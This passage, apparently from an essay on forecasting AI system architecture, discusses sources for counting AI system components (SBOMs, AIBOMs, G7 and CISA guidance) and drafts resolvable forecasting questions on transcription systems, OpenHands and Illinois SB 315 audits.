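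If a company stops publishing, the question writer could carry the last count forward, answer "no", use another source or cancel the question. Carrying the count forward or answering "no" rewards anyone who correctly predicted secrecy, even if the product changed completely. It is better to name one fallback source, such as a report by an outside auditor, and to cancel the question if that is missing too. Whether the company will keep publishing can be a separate question.

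### Where the numbers could come from

Open code is the best source, but many leading products are closed. System cards cover some of those, as GPT-5's did. However, a company writes a system card when it releases a model and may later change the product without issuing a new card.

Inventories that companies keep for security could eventually fill the gap. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX and CycloneDX among the dominant SBOM standards and argues that existing SBOMs do not capture the full complexity of AI systems. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds entries for models and datasets.

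The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies outlined such an inventory in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it with a list of fields in seven groups. The "System components" field covers the models, databases and other tools in a system. "System data flow" describes what passes between them, including outside services and the protocols agents use to communicate. Together they would supply much of the information for a component count and a design structure matrix.

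The agencies made all these fields optional. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) objects that an optional list cannot serve as a minimum, and that some fields lack the precise definitions computers would need to process them. It counts 48 fields, although the lists in the G7 document add up to 50.

An inventory's length is not a component count either, so someone who resolves a question from an inventory has to filter it with the counting rule first. *TAIBOM* (2025) notes continuing concerns about how finely SBOMs divide software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, recommends listing all components, including those that other components depend on, but sets no minimum depth. An agent's inventory could therefore list hundreds of code libraries, such as those that handle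 dates or network connections. CISA also wants separate entries for copies of a component if their details differ, whereas a component count should include copies only once.

The guidance says that if a detail is missing, the company should state whether it doesn't know the detail or is withholding it. This lets a forecaster distinguish a product with few parts from one with a secret list. But CISA added no fields for AI, and it acknowledged that cloud software changes so often that a new inventory for every version might overwhelm both the companies that produce it and those that operate it.

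ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed the use of SBOMs for ordinary software in late 2025 and received 334 responses (*SBOM Adoption State of Play*, 2026). About 78% of respondents said their organisations had begun to adopt SBOMs, but only 9% described a mature, automated process. The main obstacle, which 62% named, was making the inventories complete. About 65% of the responses came from large organisations, and companies interested in SBOMs were probably more likely to answer, so adoption elsewhere may be lower.

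Inventories for AI are further behind. In January 2026, *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributed limited adoption to low awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping the lists up to date. Six months later, Pepe, D'Amici and Izzo (2026), in *AIGen*, still found few practical tools for generating these inventories automatically in a standard format. Both papers present tools meant to solve this problem, which is a reason to stress it, but Friedman and Leiserson also call current practice "nascent".

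Better inventories may still not reach the public. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require SBOMs for products with digital elements from December 2027, but manufacturers need only list the top level of dependencies and show the list to authorities on request. Security companies also hold private data. Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) draws on more than 500 scans of its customers' AI systems in late 2025. A company like Snyk could publish a yearly median, but the result would change with its customers and scanning software, so it would need to scan the same products with the same software version each year.

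### A fixed task: transcription

> On 31 December 2028, will the most accurate open system for transcribing long English recordings with word timings use fewer trained models than the most accurate one on 1 January 2027?

Before opening the question, the writer chooses 50 hours of recordings and keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them. A system is eligible if its code and weights are public, someone nominated it at least 30 days before the test, and it marks the start of at least 95% of words to within 0.2 seconds. The winner is the eligible system that gets the fewest words wrong. If the top two systems' error rates are within 0.1 percentage points of each other, the answer is yes only if both use fewer models than the baseline system.

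WhisperX used three models for this task in 2023, but a better system may have replaced it, so the writer has to take the baseline from the best system on the question's opening date. If that system already uses only one model, the number cannot fall, and the writer should ask whether it will rise.

A yes would support Shah's view without counting against Drexler's.

### A named product: OpenHands

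> On 31 December 2028, will the default setup of OpenHands have more, fewer or about as many separately replaceable parts as on 1 January 2027?

As a made-up example, suppose the baseline is 20 parts, and in trials two trained counters given the same version differed by up to three. A later count of 22 or 23 should not resolve the question as "more", because two counters could differ by that much even if nothing had changed. The lowest count that should resolve it as "more" is 24.

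| Count on 31 December 2028 | Answer |
|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | Fewer |
| 17 to 23 | No clear change |
| 24 or more | More |

If the counters have completed only a few trials, the writer should widen the middle band, because the counters could probably disagree by more than they did in those trials.

The writer could detect smaller changes by having the same two people count the parts in both versions without knowing which is newer. If one person counts 20 parts in the older version and 23 in the newer, and the other counts 22 and 25, both find an increase of three. Much of their disagreement comes from habits that each person applies to both versions, such as listing every search tool separately, and these cancel out when one count is subtracted from the other. The writer would still need trials to learn how much each person's count varies when they repeat it.

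The terms should also count each outside agent that OpenHands can call as a single part. They should require both lists of parts as well as both totals, because a product that replaced eight of its 20 parts would resolve as "no clear change" even though its design had changed a great deal. If the project changes its name, the question applies to the version that its maintainers name as the successor. If there is no release during 2028, the question is cancelled.

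### The first Illinois audits

> By 30 June 2029, will any audit report or summary published under Illinois SB 315 give separate findings for two or more components of one AI system?

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. An audit that starts in 2028 might not finish until the end of the year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that a developer then has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A question that closes at the end of 2028 could miss some of the first audits, so June 2029 leaves a reasonable margin.

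A finding counts if it names a component and states what the auditor tested or concluded about it. One finding on a model and another on the filter that screens its requests would resolve the question as yes. Separate sections on two products would not count, nor would sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons or a diagram without findings. If the developer blacks out a finding but leaves the component's name visible, the finding still counts. If a court or a later law removes the audit requirement before any report appears, the question is cancelled.

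The starting forecast should be low, because lawyers' summaries describe audits of the company's compliance, not of a system's parts. DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks, while Skadden says it covers the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. The resolver should rely on the statute and the published reports rather than either summary. Redaction also makes a yes less likely. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists an exemption from the state's freedom of information law, so outsiders may be unable to obtain what a developer redacts.

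The question could still resolve yes, because the frameworks must cover safeguards and cybersecurity, and an auditor may find it easiest to examine a filter, a monitor and a model separately.

### Early signs

How much a sign should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the sign is under one outcome than under the other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3, that OpenHands will have more parts. A sign that is two times more likely if the number of parts is going to rise than if it isn't changes the odds to 4 to 3, or about 57%.

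| Sign | Change to the forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new model works equally well with much of its harness switched off | Fewer parts | Developers can remove parts that no longer help |
| A developer trains document search or safety checking into its main model and retires the separate one | Fewer trained models | One network has taken over another's job |
| The price gap between cheap and expensive models widens | More trained models | Sending easy questions to a cheap model saves more |
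| Competing products adopt the same plugin format | More parts | Developers can reuse one tool in many products |
| Regulators require an independent check on a system's actions | More parts | Developers cannot merge the check into the model |
| Developers begin training existing parts together | Same count, stronger coupling | The parts adapt to each other but keep their names |
| A major agent product switches from text messages to vectors | Same count, fewer legible links | People can no longer read what passes between agents |

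Longer inventories after December 2027 should hardly change a forecast of the true number of parts. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies, manufacturers will have to document components that were already in their products, so the lists may grow even if the products stay the same. To distinguish better documentation from real growth, a forecaster can check whether the newly listed components were already in older versions of the software.
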